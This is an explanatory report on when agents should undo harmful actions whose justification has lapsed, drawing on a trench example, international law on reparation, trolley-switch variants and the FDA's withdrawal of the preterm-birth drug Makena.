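# When to undo an action whose justification has failed

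## What undoing an action means, and how its justification can lapse

People and institutions often harm or endanger someone for the sake of a good result, and computer programs now do so too. A surgeon cuts into a patient, a city closes a street of shops to lay a tram line, and an automated assistant deletes old files to make room for a backup. In this report, such an action is called a harmful means, and an agent is any person, institution or program that acts on the world by choice or by design. The justification for a harmful means depends partly on what happens later, so it can fail after the agent has acted. The agent may then try to undo what it did. Undoing, or reversal, is a further action meant to remove the effects of an earlier one. When an agent ought to attempt reversal, and what it owes if it cannot, are old questions in ethics, medicine and law, and engineers who build software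 agents have recently begun to face them too.

An action's justification lapses when the reason that made the action acceptable no longer holds. Suppose a weather service forecasts heavy rain, and a householder digs a trench across her neighbour's lawn to lead the water away from both their cellars. He is travelling and she cannot reach him. The trench ruins his turf, but she thinks two dry cellars are worth it. Her justification could lapse in several ways over the following days. The outcome could fail, if the rain comes and water gets into the cellars anyway. She could learn that the neighbour had a drain put in last year and nobody needed a trench. Or her moral judgement could change while the facts stay as she took them to be, if she comes to think that keeping a cellar dry doesn't entitle anyone to dig up another person's garden without asking.

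They differ mostly in what they imply about the past. If the trench fails, the householder may have made no mistake, since a bet at fair odds can lose. If she learns about the drain, she was mistaken about a fact, though perhaps anybody would have been. If her moral judgement changes, the digging was wrong by the standard she now holds, and would have been even if both cellars had stayed dry. Real cases tend to mix these. A failed outcome, for example, is often also evidence of how good the odds were.

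### Stopping, restoring, paying and apologising

If the householder stops digging halfway, the harm stops growing, but the half-dug trench is still there. If she fills it in and relays the turf, she reverses what she did, and if the lawn ends up as it was before, her reversal is a restoration. If the grass dies, she can compensate the neighbour by paying for new turf or giving him something else he values as much. Compensation makes up for an effect without removing it. An apology doesn't repair the lawn, but it acknowledges to the neighbour that she wronged him, which payment alone may not do. Whatever harm or change remains after all this, such as a summer without a lawn, is the residue.

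International law separates these remedies in much the same way. The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, adopted by the UN's International Law Commission, require a state to cease a wrongful act if it is continuing. Reparation is a separate duty, and a United Nations report from the drafting of the Articles lists restitution, compensation and satisfaction as its three major forms. Restitution means restoring the earlier situation, while satisfaction includes acknowledgement and formal apology. Under Article 14, an act can be over while its effects continue, in which case there is nothing left to cease. For example, parking across a neighbour's drive is a continuing wrong that the driver can end by moving the car. Once someone has finished digging a trench, however, only reparation can address the hole.

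The Articles also deal with one sort of lapse directly. A state may plead necessity for breaking an obligation if, among other conditions, the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Under Article 27, the state must comply with the obligation again to the extent that the emergency has passed, and the question of compensation for material loss stays open. The end of the emergency therefore removes the permission from then on but does not make the earlier act wrong. (Whether people owe compensation for justified harm is a separate dispute with its own literature.) The rule fits less well where the emergency never existed. The necessity article is worded to require that the act *is* the only way to meet the peril, so a state that was honestly mistaken about the peril would seem never to have had the excuse.

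Full restoration is an ideal. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time is linear, so the neighbour will not get that summer back. This strict sense is of little use in making decisions, and it makes more sense to ask how reversible an action is. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, proposes defining reversibility as the extent to which an action's effects would fade if the agent stopped sustaining them, together with the extent to which the agent could remove them by trying. Trodden grass recovers once people stop walking on it, but a rumour does not go away by itself, and a person who starts one with a single remark may have to track down everyone who has since heard it.

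### Right on the evidence and bad in the event

The philosopher Frank Jackson published an example in 1991 that counts against inferring from a bad outcome that the agent should not have acted. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) builds on it. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which. Jackson concludes that she ought to prescribe drug A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three.

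In a variant of this case, John has a rare and undetectable allergy, and drug A leaves him far worse off than his skin complaint did. Jill's decision was still a good one on the evidence, even though it turned out badly. If she had gambled on drug B and cured him, her decision would have been reckless despite the lucky result.

Mason calls the two standards objectivism and prospectivism. Objectivists hold that the right action is the one that would actually have the best consequences, while prospectivists hold that it is the one that would be rational to choose given the agent's unavoidable ignorance. Mason defends prospectivism, but some philosophers do not accept that the example settles the matter. Fred Feldman considers a case with the same structure and insists that the doctor ought to prescribe whatever would in fact be best. *A Consequentialist Distinction* (2008) offers a compromise,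 on which we ought to *do* what maximizes actual value and ought to *try* to do what maximizes expected value. Mason grants that people use both standards in ordinary speech. If Jill later finds out that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she may well say that B would have been the right one, because she wants to do better next time.

This dispute matters little for undoing an action. When the justification lapses, the objectivist and the prospectivist have the same evidence about what would help John now, so they would choose the same antidote. They differ over how Jill should describe what she did. If she acted rightly, she owes John treatment and an explanation, but she hardly needs to confess to wrongdoing.

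A changed moral judgement is harder to excuse in this way. Mason's standard requires a reasonable understanding of value as well as reasonable beliefs and estimates of probability. Suppose the householder used to think she could dig up other people's gardens whenever she saw a use for it. No reasonable person holds that view, so her digging was wrong by the prospective standard too, on the day she did it, and she cannot defend it as a reasonable risk that turned out badly. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, raises a related objection to Jackson. In her example, a woman whose watch has been stolen suspects the one African American in the room because of crime statistics. Heydari Fard holds that the suspicion is rational in decision theory's narrow sense but that the woman is still to blame for it. The example is flawed, since a group's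 share of all crimes supports no such inference unless one also knows how large the group is. Even so, acting correctly on the probabilities does not guarantee that one has acted well.

### What a lapse leaves open

Undoing an action is a new action and needs its own justification. If the trench has failed, that alone does not show that the householder should fill it in. Filling it takes labour, the wheelbarrow leaves new ruts, and she may do the job badly. She may also need permission, because the neighbour might prefer the money or might now want a pond.

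The weekend she spent digging is no reason to keep the trench. Economists call an expense that nobody can recover a sunk cost, and Steele (1996) states the usual doctrine that the only costs to weigh in a decision are those it can still avoid, all of which lie in the future. Past losses are no reason to fill the trench either. The rose bushes that died under the spoil heap will stay dead whether or not she fills it, so they add nothing to the benefit of filling it. She may still owe the neighbour for the roses, though, because the doctrine is about costs and does not cancel debts.

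Not everyone agrees that past sacrifices are irrelevant to whether to continue. *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. If other people have made significant sacrifices for a valuable goal, one might reasonably prefer that their sacrifices not be in vain, which gives a reason to carry on. This argument has some merit, but it is dangerous when someone has used a harmful means, because the person who imposed the sacrifice can claim that only more of the same will redeem it. The preference carries more weight when the people who made the sacrifices express it themselves.

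There is also reliance, meaning whatever other people have built or decided on the assumption that the action stands. Another resident down the hill has seen the trench and led his gutter into it. If the householder fills it in, she floods a man who had no part in her decision. Reliance usually grows with time, so a lapse that she notices late is often harder to correct than one she notices at once. Reliance is one reason lawyers distinguish annulment, which treats an act as void from the start, from repeal, which ends its force only from then on.

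### A small model

Some arithmetic helps show how much can depend on whether an action can be undone. Suppose an action brings a benefit *G* with probability *p* and causes a harm *h* if nobody undoes it. If the benefit arrives, the agent leaves the action in place and the harm stands. If the benefit doesn't arrive, the agent can try to reverse the action. The attempt subtracts *c* from the value of the outcome whether or not it works, and with probability *q* it works and removes a share *r* of the harm.

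After a failure, then, the attempt saves *q·r·h* on average and costs *c*. It is worth making when *q·r·h* is greater than *c*. An agent who plans from the start to make the attempt if the benefit fails can value the whole course of action as

*pG* − *h* + (1 − *p*)(*q·r·h* − *c*)

In this example, the householder's trench has a 40 per cent chance (*p* = 0.4) of doing 100 units of good (*G* = 100), and it does 50 units of damage (*h* = 50). A successful refilling repairs four fifths of the damage (*r* = 0.8) but uses up 10 units of value (*c* = 10). Without refilling, the trench has an expected value of 40 − 50 = −10, so she should not dig it. The table gives the expected value for different chances that refilling works.

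| Chance that reversal works (*q*) | Net gain from attempting it after a failure | Value of the whole action |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt | – | −10 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | −4 |
| 0.67 | about 17 | about 0 |
| 1 | 30 | +8 |

The action is worth +8 if undoing always works and −4 if it works half the time. The benefit, its probability and the harm are the same in every row, so an action can be acceptable *only* because the agent assumes it can reliably undo it. On these figures, undoing has to work about two times in three for the action to be worth taking. If *q* is between a quarter and two thirds, the agent should not take the action, but if it already has, it should try to undo it after a failure.

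The opposite can happen too. Suppose the householder digs because she believes the trench has a 60 per cent chance of working, which makes digging worth +10 without counting the option to undo it. Before the rain arrives, she learns that the true chance is 40 per cent. She must decide then whether to fill in the trench, as she cannot do so later. The lawn is already ruined. If she leaves the trench, she keeps an expected benefit of 40. If she fills it in, and is certain to succeed, she gives up that benefit and repairs 40 units of damage at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 30. On these figures, she should leave the trench in place, even though she would not have dug it had she known the true chance.

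Many people will object to that, likely because of what the model leaves out. It adds up good and harm regardless of who gets which. The trench was dug in the neighbour's lawn, and in the version where only her cellar stays dry, he gets nothing in return. The model also ignores rights. If he has a right that nobody dig up his garden, a positive total does not justify the digging, and after the justification lapses he may be entitled to have the trench filled even if filling it does more harm than good. Duties to particular victims are missing too, since 40 units of repair to his lawn count the same as 40 units of kindness to a stranger.

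These omissions matter most when reversal looks easiest. If undoing an action had no downside, always worked and reversed everything, the formula would reduce to *p*(*G* − *h*), which is positive whenever the benefit is larger than the harm, however small the chance of getting it. An agent who believed actions could be undone this way could justify one long shot after another while other people bore the harm.

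### The value of waiting for information

The alternative to undoing a harmful action is to wait until one knows more before acting. Suppose the householder could find out for free, before digging, whether the trench would work. She would dig only in the 40 per cent of cases where it does, gaining 100 − 50 = 50 each time, so the option to wait would be worth 0.4 × 50 = 20. A perfect undo button would also give her 20, compared with +8 from the reliable but imperfect reversal. The difference of 12 comes from the 60 per cent chance of losing 20, by paying 10 to refill the trench and leaving 10 units of damage unrepaired.

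In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out the general idea using the example of wild land that, once built on, could never be made wild again. If people will learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it now has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, because it leaves both choices open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later examined how this relates to the option value in irreversible business investments. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis applies the idea only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If nobody can resolve the uncertainty, delay gains nothing. Even when the idea applies, the extra value has to be weighed against what delay loses. *Adding important nuances* notes that delay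 often reduces the benefit and can mean missing the moment altogether, as it would for a householder still gathering evidence when the rain starts.

Waiting before using a harmful means is also informative only if the information will arrive without the agent acting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) observes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about the consequences of development would arrive with time, whether or not anyone decided to develop. Often the agent has to act to learn. She can't find out whether this trench drains this slope by leaving the lawn alone, but she can start with a short trial trench and stack the turf so that she can put it back.

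## The trolley switch that is pulled and then pulled back

A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, generally think he should pull it. Deontologists, who think some actions are wrong even when they lead to better results, are divided, because pulling the switch kills someone who was in no danger. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) held that he may pull it. Suppose Aaron, a bystander, pulls the switch but comes to think he had no right to before the trolley reaches the junction. Should he pull it back?

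Aaron pulls a switch to divert a trolley from five people to one, then decides that this was wrong before the trolley reaches the one. *The Trolley Problem and Reversibility*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, raises the question of whether he should pull the switch back. It seems that he should, since he now believes he is about to kill someone wrongfully and can easily prevent it. But if he had walked in a minute later and found the trolley already heading for the one, he would have had to leave the switch alone under his new principle, because moving it would kill five. The only difference between the two cases is that in the first, Aaron set the switch himself.

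Aaron's justification has failed only because of a change in moral judgement, and he can still restore the earlier state completely because the trolley has not reached the junction. The case is useful because it lacks the usual practical reasons for leaving things alone.

### Who touched the switch before

The post first adds Bob, who watches Aaron divert the trolley. If Aaron had no right to do that, perhaps Bob should pull the switch back, as most people would stop a thief or a killer if they could. The variant tests whether the duty to undo a wrong falls only on the person who did it. But the comparison with theft makes the case for pulling it back look stronger than it is, because returning the trolley to its first track would kill five people, while a thief made to return a wallet loses only something he had no claim to.

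Next, Aaron explains that the trolley was heading for the one until a third person, Cameron, diverted it towards the five, so Aaron was only putting it back. By the same reasoning, Bob should now leave the switch alone, even though he saw the lever move in exactly the same way. The variant tests whether a duty can depend on events that happened before anyone now deciding arrived. Such dependence is common with property, although the post calls it very strange. Whether Bob may take a wallet out of Aaron's hand, for example, depends on how Aaron got it. The more serious difficulty is that Bob may have no way to check Aaron's story before the trolley arrives.

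In the wind variant, a gust is about to move the switch when Bob moves it first. "Putting things back" could now mean restoring the state before Bob acted or producing the state that would have existed without him. Each state is a possible baseline for measuring an agent's effects, and the gust makes the two differ. The gust does not excuse Bob's pull. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts an example in which an SS officer tortures someone to death, though a colleague would have done the same if the officer had stayed home with a sore throat. The officer is still the killer. But the gust does strengthen the case against pulling the switch back, because the five would have survived without Bob's help, and pulling it back would leave them worse off than if he had never acted.

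One objection is that Aaron may undo his own interference, but Bob would be interfering afresh. The post answers this in steps. Surely it would be fine to lock the switch before anyone thought of touching it. If there is no lock, a device that resets the switch after every pull seems just as good, and if there is no device, Bob could stand there and do the same job. It probably doesn't matter much that a person does the resetting, but the first step is open to dispute. People who think the diversion is permissible will object to the lock as they would to chaining up a lifeboat, while those who think it is murder will welcome the lock and may not mind Bob either.

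Finally, a president orders a drone strike that will kill a terrorist and some bystanders, to prevent a larger number of deaths. The next morning he decides that he had no right to order it and calls it off. It is hard to imagine a deontologist objecting. The post then supposes that the trolley switch only sends an instruction to the driver, so that pulling it back is also rescinding an order. This variant tests whether cancelling an action that has not yet taken effect counts as interference.

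### A second wrong, or none

Several commenters reply that each deliberate pull is a fresh wrong. One compares Aaron to a pedestrian who crosses at a red light and then crosses back to undo the offence, breaking the law twice. The post's author responds with a case in which the trolley is five minutes away, there is no chance that the lever will stick, and pulling it and then pulling it back would save somebody's job. Doing this is clearly better than leaving the lever alone, so merely pulling it cannot be the wrong. The author suggests that the wrong is pulling it without intending to pull it back. The author also offers a closer analogy than the pedestrian, in which someone tells his friends to cross at a red light, then changes his mind and stops them before they leave the kerb.

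This shows that touching the lever is not wrong in itself. But some commenters meant that nobody may decide who lives and who dies. The job-saving pulls do not count against that rule, because they leave everyone's fate unchanged. Aaron, however, cannot comply with it. He has already made one such decision, and if he leaves the lever where it is, knowing that he could move it, he confirms that decision.

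Another commenter thinks the two pulls differ in intent. Aaron first meant to sacrifice one person to save several, and now he means to undo a wrong, so a deontologist can consistently forbid the first pull and allow the second. But intent can't be the whole answer, because Bob also means to undo a wrong, and this reply would give him as much freedom as Aaron. There is also some doubt that intentions affect what people may do. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, imagines a driver who turns the trolley away from five people only because his enemy is on the other track, and thinks the driver may still turn it.

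### Taking back one's own rescue

A more promising way to separate Aaron from Bob is to ask who provided the protection that the second pull removes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test by the philosopher Jeff McMahan for cases in which someone removes a barrier protecting another person. Under this test, the remover merely allows the harm if he provided the barrier himself and it either needs more from him to keep working or is not yet working. Otherwise he does the harm. For example, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to give away a tenth of his income to save lives in a poor village. If he phones to stop the payment, he lets the villagers die but doesn't kill them. By contrast, someone who pulls away a firefighter's net while his enemy is falling towards it kills his enemy.

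McMahan's test gives a plausible result here, though he did not design it for trolley switches. Aaron provided the five with their protection, which has no effect until the trolley reaches the junction. If he pulls the switch back before then, he lets them die, just as he would have by never touching it. Bob did not provide the protection, so if he pulls the switch back, he kills five people to save one. He might instead count as letting them die if he acts on Aaron's behalf, which McMahan allows, for example if Aaron has walked away and shouts to him to reverse the switch.

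The test is controversial. Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett treat every removal of a barrier as doing harm, so on their accounts Aaron too would kill the five. That seems too strict for cancelled plans. The essay *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* points out that if stopping a donation counted as killing, people would have to be careful about setting up automatic payments to charity, because cancelling them would be worse than never starting them.

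### Letting oneself do harm

If Aaron leaves the switch alone, the man on the side track dies without Aaron doing anything further. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm. In the standard example, from Jason Hanna, someone puts lethal poison in a teapot in the morning, and her victim will drink from it in the afternoon unless she warns him. If she stays silent, she will have killed him, even though she does not poison him a second time.

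Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, uses two variants to explain why the poisoner's silence fits neither doing harm nor merely allowing it. In the first, she has time to warn her victim or to save two strangers from drowning, but not both. Intuitively she should warn the victim, which is hard to explain unless her silence would count as killing him. In the second, two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over a stranger stuck in the road. Intuitively she may not do this. But if silence were killing, she would be choosing between killing two people and killing one, and driving on would be the lesser evil.

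Thomson had already made the second point. A surgeon poisons five patients to inherit their money and then repents. He can save them only by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. Thomson thinks he must not operate, even though he will then have murdered five people. If saving five lives does not justify killing the young man, the surgeon cannot justify it by adding that his moral record would improve.

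An agent may be permitted to do more when he can redirect a threat. Kamm imagines a trolley driver who is thrown from his runaway trolley and lands beside a switch. If he does nothing, he lets five people die at that moment, but he also becomes their killer, because he started the trolley. Kamm thinks he may turn the trolley towards one person, but may not topple a man off a bridge to stop it. Causing a danger therefore does not permit someone to use every means of ending it.

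Unruh himself argues that letting oneself do harm is a way of allowing harm, made worse by a special obligation to the victim. Endangering someone wrongs him even before any harm occurs, and people owe more to those they have wronged than to strangers. The reason to stop one's own threat is therefore stronger than the reason to help strangers but weaker than the reason not to do harm. Hanna considered and rejected this idea. He describes a woman who will become violent in her sleep unless she buys an expensive drug. Intuitively, she should buy it even though donating the money would prevent more harm, yet she has not wronged anyone so far. Unruh replies that people also have obligations to those they can foresee wronging.

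Unruh thinks the obligation can hold even when the agent was not at fault. If one of the tea drinkers had mislabelled a jar of arsenic as sugar, the poisoner would be blameless, but she should still leave the strangers and hurry back to the tea drinkers once she learns the truth.

The obligation would have to be very strong to match people's intuitions. In the encyclopedia's version of the first variant, five strangers are drowning, and intuitively the poisoner must still save her one victim. If her only choice is whom to save, his claim on her must outweigh all five of theirs. Unruh also considers an agent who isn't sure whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea, and who can either pour it away or save five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic. Unruh finds it intuitive that she may pour the tea away even if she is only 75 per cent sure it is poisoned. Ingmar Persson objects that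 such concern with one's own wrongs has an air of "repulsive moral self-indulgence". Unruh's account partly answers this objection, because the obligation is to the victim and not to the agent's own record. But it doesn't explain why five strangers should count for so little, and Unruh accepts that the strength of the intuition needs a justification.

If Unruh is right, Aaron has a special obligation to the man on the side track and none yet to the five, whom he did not endanger. If McMahan is also right that pulling the switch back would let the five die rather than kill them, Aaron should pull it back, provided his first pull was wrong.

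Unruh raises an objection to this in discussing another of Hanna's cases. An agent has started a threat to five people. She presses a button that will save them but kill one person, and a second button would cancel the effect of the first. Hanna thinks a deontologist who forbids pressing the first button would presumably require the agent to press the second, because it would be very odd to forbid her to start the process but allow her to let it run. Unruh responds that once the agent has pressed the first button, the five are safe, and it may be wrong to endanger them again. She leaves the case open and notes that counting lives doesn't obviously settle it, since either principle could require the agent to save the smaller group. Aaron's position is a little easier because he never started the trolley, but the five on his track are also safe for the moment.

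Institutions can be in the same position as the poisoner. In one of Unruh's examples, a city council bought cheap, faulty switch equipment years ago and now fails to replace it. The council lets itself do harm, whereas a pressure group that could have persuaded it to act merely allows the harm. Unruh thinks a government can remain the same agent after its members change, so a new official may have to undo something she personally opposed.

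### Changing one's mind again

If Aaron's second thoughts are mistaken, pulling the switch back kills five people and corrects no wrong. They could be mistaken, because people who have thought about the trolley problem for decades still change their minds. In 1985 Thomson held that a bystander may turn the trolley, but in 2008 she concluded that he may not. She imagined that he could also turn it onto himself. She argued that he has no duty to do that, but that if he is unwilling to die to save the five, he may not make someone else die to save them. She thought this held even when he could not turn the trolley onto himself. William Fitzpatrick replied that morality cannot demand such an extreme sacrifice, and that the reasons to save the five remain. In her 2013 lectures, Kamm defended something like Thomson's earlier view, so a bystander who deferred to each of them in turn would have changed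 his mind twice about whether to turn the trolley.

Suppose Aaron has five minutes and reconsiders every minute. His confidence that the trolley should go to the side track runs 54, 47, 53, 46 and 54 per cent. If he always follows the view that currently seems more likely, he pulls the switch five times. Suppose also that the wrong setting is 100 units worse than the right one, and that each pull adds 10 units of expected harm because the lever might jam and derail the trolley. (A strict deontologist may refuse to put the two settings on one scale, but can still be unsure which is right.) Aaron is never more than 54 per cent confident that the other setting is better, so the expected gain from changing it is at most 54 − 46 = 8 units, which is less than the expected harm from a pull. The five pulls together add 50 units of expected harm and leave the switch where a single pull would have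 put it.

A rule of pulling the switch only when the expected gain exceeds the 10 units lost by pulling it would prevent this. With confidence *p* that the other setting is right, a pull gains (2*p* − 1) × 100 units on average, so *p* must be above 55 per cent. Under this rule, Aaron would never have touched the switch. If each pull lost 40 units, he would need to be more than 70 per cent confident.

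The threshold is less help if his views swing widely. Suppose his confidence runs 70, 30, 70, 30 and 70 per cent. Each pull now has an expected gain of 40 units and passes the test, but he again makes five pulls and loses 50 units by making them. If he waited until the last safe moment and pulled once, he would gain 40 and lose 10. He can wait because the switch does nothing until the trolley reaches it. Swings like these should also make him distrust his confidence, since someone who can predict that he will soon believe the opposite should not be 70 per cent sure now.

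He could instead require a fixed level of confidence, such as 80 per cent, before any pull. In the second example he would then never pull the switch, and he would miss the 30 units that one late pull would have gained. It also matters whether the rule covers the first pull. If Aaron diverts the trolley on 54 per cent confidence and then requires 80 per cent before pulling the switch back, his caution puts the man on the side track at greater risk.

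Locking the switch after the first pull would stop the wavering. Unruh considers a button that prevents the agent from cancelling later. She may press it if cancelling would be wrong, but it seems she ought not to press it if she ought to cancel. An agent who is unsure whether she ought to cancel therefore has a reason to leave the switch unlocked while she still has time to learn more.

Two people can produce the same instability. If Aaron is sure the trolley should go one way and Bob is sure it should go the other, each has a reason to undo the other's last pull. One commenter on the post suggests that whoever is less sure should yield, which would end the struggle but favour overconfident people. Another compares the tracks to a ship, where everyone who boards knows that the captain has the last word. That rule seems better when someone has that authority, but it settles only who decides,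 and that person can also change their mind.

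## Makena, a drug withdrawn after its expected benefit failed to appear

No future event will show Aaron which of his views about the trolley was right, but regulators who allow a drug on uncertain evidence can name the benefit they expect and order a trial to look for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this in 2011 with Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The trial found no benefit, and the agency withdrew its approval in 2023, four years after the maker announced the result.

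### Approval on an early sign

To sell a drug in the United States, a maker normally has to show that the drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer, or that it improves a measurement known to predict such a benefit. For a slow disease, showing this can take many years. In 1992 the FDA created a faster route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious conditions. The maker may rely on an early sign that is only "reasonably likely" to predict the benefit, but it must then run a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit itself. If that trial fails, the agency may withdraw the drug through an expedited procedure. The FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) presents quick withdrawal as the safeguard for early approval.

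Early approval is a mild example of a harmful means, because it exposes patients to side effects for a benefit that may not exist. Unlike the neighbour with the trench in his lawn, patients can refuse the drug, but most will take approval to mean that the drug works.

Makena was a weekly injection of hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a synthetic hormone. It was for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth prematurely, meaning before 37 weeks. The injections began around the fourth or fifth month of pregnancy.

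The case for Makena came from a single trial, which ran from 1999 to 2002 at 19 American university centres. Researchers gave 310 women the drug and 153 a placebo. Of the women on the drug, 37 per cent gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent of those on placebo. The difference was large, but there were two reasons to be careful with it.

One weakness in the evidence was that the drug looked good only because the placebo group did much worse than expected. When the researchers planned the trial, they expected about 37 per cent of untreated women to give birth early, and the treated women gave birth early at that same rate. The other weakness was that a longer pregnancy is only a proxy for a healthy baby. The causes of early labour are poorly understood, and if it sometimes begins because the womb has become harmful to the baby, a drug that delays it could leave the baby worse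 off. The researchers had not planned to test the drug's effect on newborns' health. When the FDA asked for an analysis afterwards, newborns in the drug group did somewhat better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The FDA's outside advisers saw these problems in 2006 and voted 16 to 5 that births before 37 weeks were not an adequate stand-in for newborns' health, although most would have accepted births before 35 weeks. The FDA turned the application down twice. By the third attempt, in 2010, new research had shown that babies born between 34 and 37 weeks fare worse than babies born at term. On that basis the agency accepted the 37-week measure, and it approved Makena in February 2011.

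Agency staff still maintain that the evidence was sufficient at the time, but say they would have refused the drug if they had had both trials. These positions are consistent, just as Jill could be right to prescribe drug A even though John turned out to be allergic to it. Still, the 2006 vote shows that informed people looked at the same trial and thought approving the drug was a poor bet.

### The confirmatory trial

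The confirmatory trial, called PROLONG, began in 2009, before the approval, and finished in 2018. The approval caused much of the delay, because few American women wanted to join a trial in which they might get a placebo once their doctors could prescribe Makena. The maker therefore recruited mainly abroad. Of the 1,708 women who took part, 36 per cent were in Russia, 25 per cent in Ukraine and 23 per cent in the United States.

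To succeed, the drug had to reduce both births before 35 weeks and an index of harm to newborns, but it reduced neither. The index counted deaths and serious complications such as respiratory distress, severe bleeding in the brain and sepsis. The table compares the results with those of the first trial.

| Outcome | First trial, drug | First trial, placebo | PROLONG, drug | PROLONG, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
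| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Newborn death or serious complication | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

Chance alone doesn't easily explain the gap between the trials. For births before 37 weeks, the estimated risk on the drug was between 0.54 and 0.84 times the risk on placebo in the first trial, and between 0.88 and 1.28 times in PROLONG. These ranges don't overlap. Either the drug works in some women and not in others, or something about one of the trials was misleading. The first trial is more likely to have been misleading, because its placebo group was unusual and it stopped recruiting early, after an interim look at the data. Trials that stop when the benefit looks large tend to overstate it.

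PROLONG was less precise about harm to newborns, the outcome that matters most. The range for the relative risk ran from 0.68 to 1.61, which is consistent with either a real benefit or a real harm.

### Four years from result to withdrawal

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approves Makena | February 2011 | – |
| Maker announces PROLONG's result | March 2019 | 8 years |
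| Outside advisers review the result | October 2019 | nearly 8 months |
| FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | October 2020 | 11 months |
| Public hearing | October 2022 | 2 years |
| Presiding officer recommends withdrawal | January 2023 | 3 months |
| FDA withdraws approval | April 2023 | under 3 months |

The longest delay after the result was the wait for a hearing. The maker requested one within days of the proposal, as it was entitled to do. The agency took ten months to grant the request and another fourteen to hold the hearing, while the parties argued over documents, the questions for the advisers and the choice of advisers. Janet Woodcock, then the acting commissioner, stood aside because she had worked on the drug.

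Celia Witten, a senior official from a different part of the FDA, presided over the public hearing. According to her *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023), the advisers voted 15 to 0 that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit to newborns. Thirteen voted that the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena prevents premature birth, one voted that it did, and one abstained. They then voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market while the maker ran another trial.

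Other withdrawals have been faster. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 through the same route and withdrew that approval in November 2011, after later evidence showed no improvement in survival.

Some doctors cut their use of Makena before the agency acted. The maker told the hearing that use of the treatment had fallen by 45 per cent since PROLONG was published. Professional societies, however, were still recommending Makena in 2022, or at least advising doctors to consider it.

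### Whether PROLONG studied the wrong women

Covis, which owned the drug by the time of the hearing, conceded that PROLONG had not confirmed the benefit, but argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk. They differed from the women in the first trial in their obstetric history, race, education and substance use, and only 2 per cent had a short cervix, a known risk factor. Covis also said that the trial was too small to detect an effect because there were so few early births in the placebo group.

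One adviser observed that the results showed no trend in either direction. The point about size would carry more weight if they had favoured the drug without reaching significance.

The argument about risk is stronger, because a drug can work in some people and not in others. But it could explain the results only if Makena worked better in women at higher risk, not just if those women had more premature births. Agency staff looked for such a difference in both trials. In the first, Makena worked no better for Black women than for others, and no better for women whose earlier baby had come before 34 weeks. In PROLONG, it didn't work in any of the groups the researchers had specified in advance.

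Covis then offered a group of its own, 87 of the 1,708 women, in whom the drug seemed to delay birth on a measure that the trial had not originally used. Anyone who divides a large trial in enough ways will find a group like this, and Covis itself called the analysis "hypothesis generating". In a worse attempt earlier, the company had chosen a higher-risk group partly by how often women on placebo at each clinic gave birth early. Some clinics will have had a high rate of early births on placebo by chance, and selecting those clinics can make even an ineffective drug look effective.

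Race was the hardest part of the dispute. Premature birth particularly affects Black women in the United States, and a speaker for one patient coalition objected that the agency was relying on a trial of mostly white European women. PROLONG's American clinics enrolled only 113 Black women, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Observational studies have since provided some of the missing evidence. *Progesterone therapy for prevention of recurrent spontaneous preterm birth*, a retrospective study of minority patients, adds to the doubts about the first trial, and cites earlier research on more than 800 mostly Black and high-risk white women in which the drug did not prolong pregnancy to 35 weeks. Such studies are weak evidence, since doctors may give the drug to the women they are most worried about, but they do not support the idea that Makena works in the women who were underrepresented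 in PROLONG.

### Who had to prove what

The adviser who abstained explained that nobody had shown either that Makena works or that it doesn't. Another, who voted no, said that they were "back to square zero". The two advisers read the evidence the same way but voted differently because they disagreed about what should happen when nobody knows whether a drug works.

Under American drug law, a drug qualifies only if its maker has substantial evidence that it works. The FDA therefore only had to show that Makena's two trials together no longer amounted to substantial evidence. It didn't have to prove that the drug was useless, or even that the first trial was wrong. Covis, the maker, repeatedly argued that the second trial, PROLONG, did not "invalidate" the first. FDA staff agreed but said that this made no difference.

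In practice the burden was much less clear. The law allows the FDA to withdraw a drug whose confirmatory trial has failed but does not require it to, so Covis could concede the failure and still argue for keeping the drug. Covis argued that withdrawal might lead pharmacies to mix their own versions under looser quality controls and would leave at-risk women with no approved treatment. It also pointed out that the FDA had left two other drugs, Iressa and Proamatine, on the market after failed trials, and argued that a new trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed approved.

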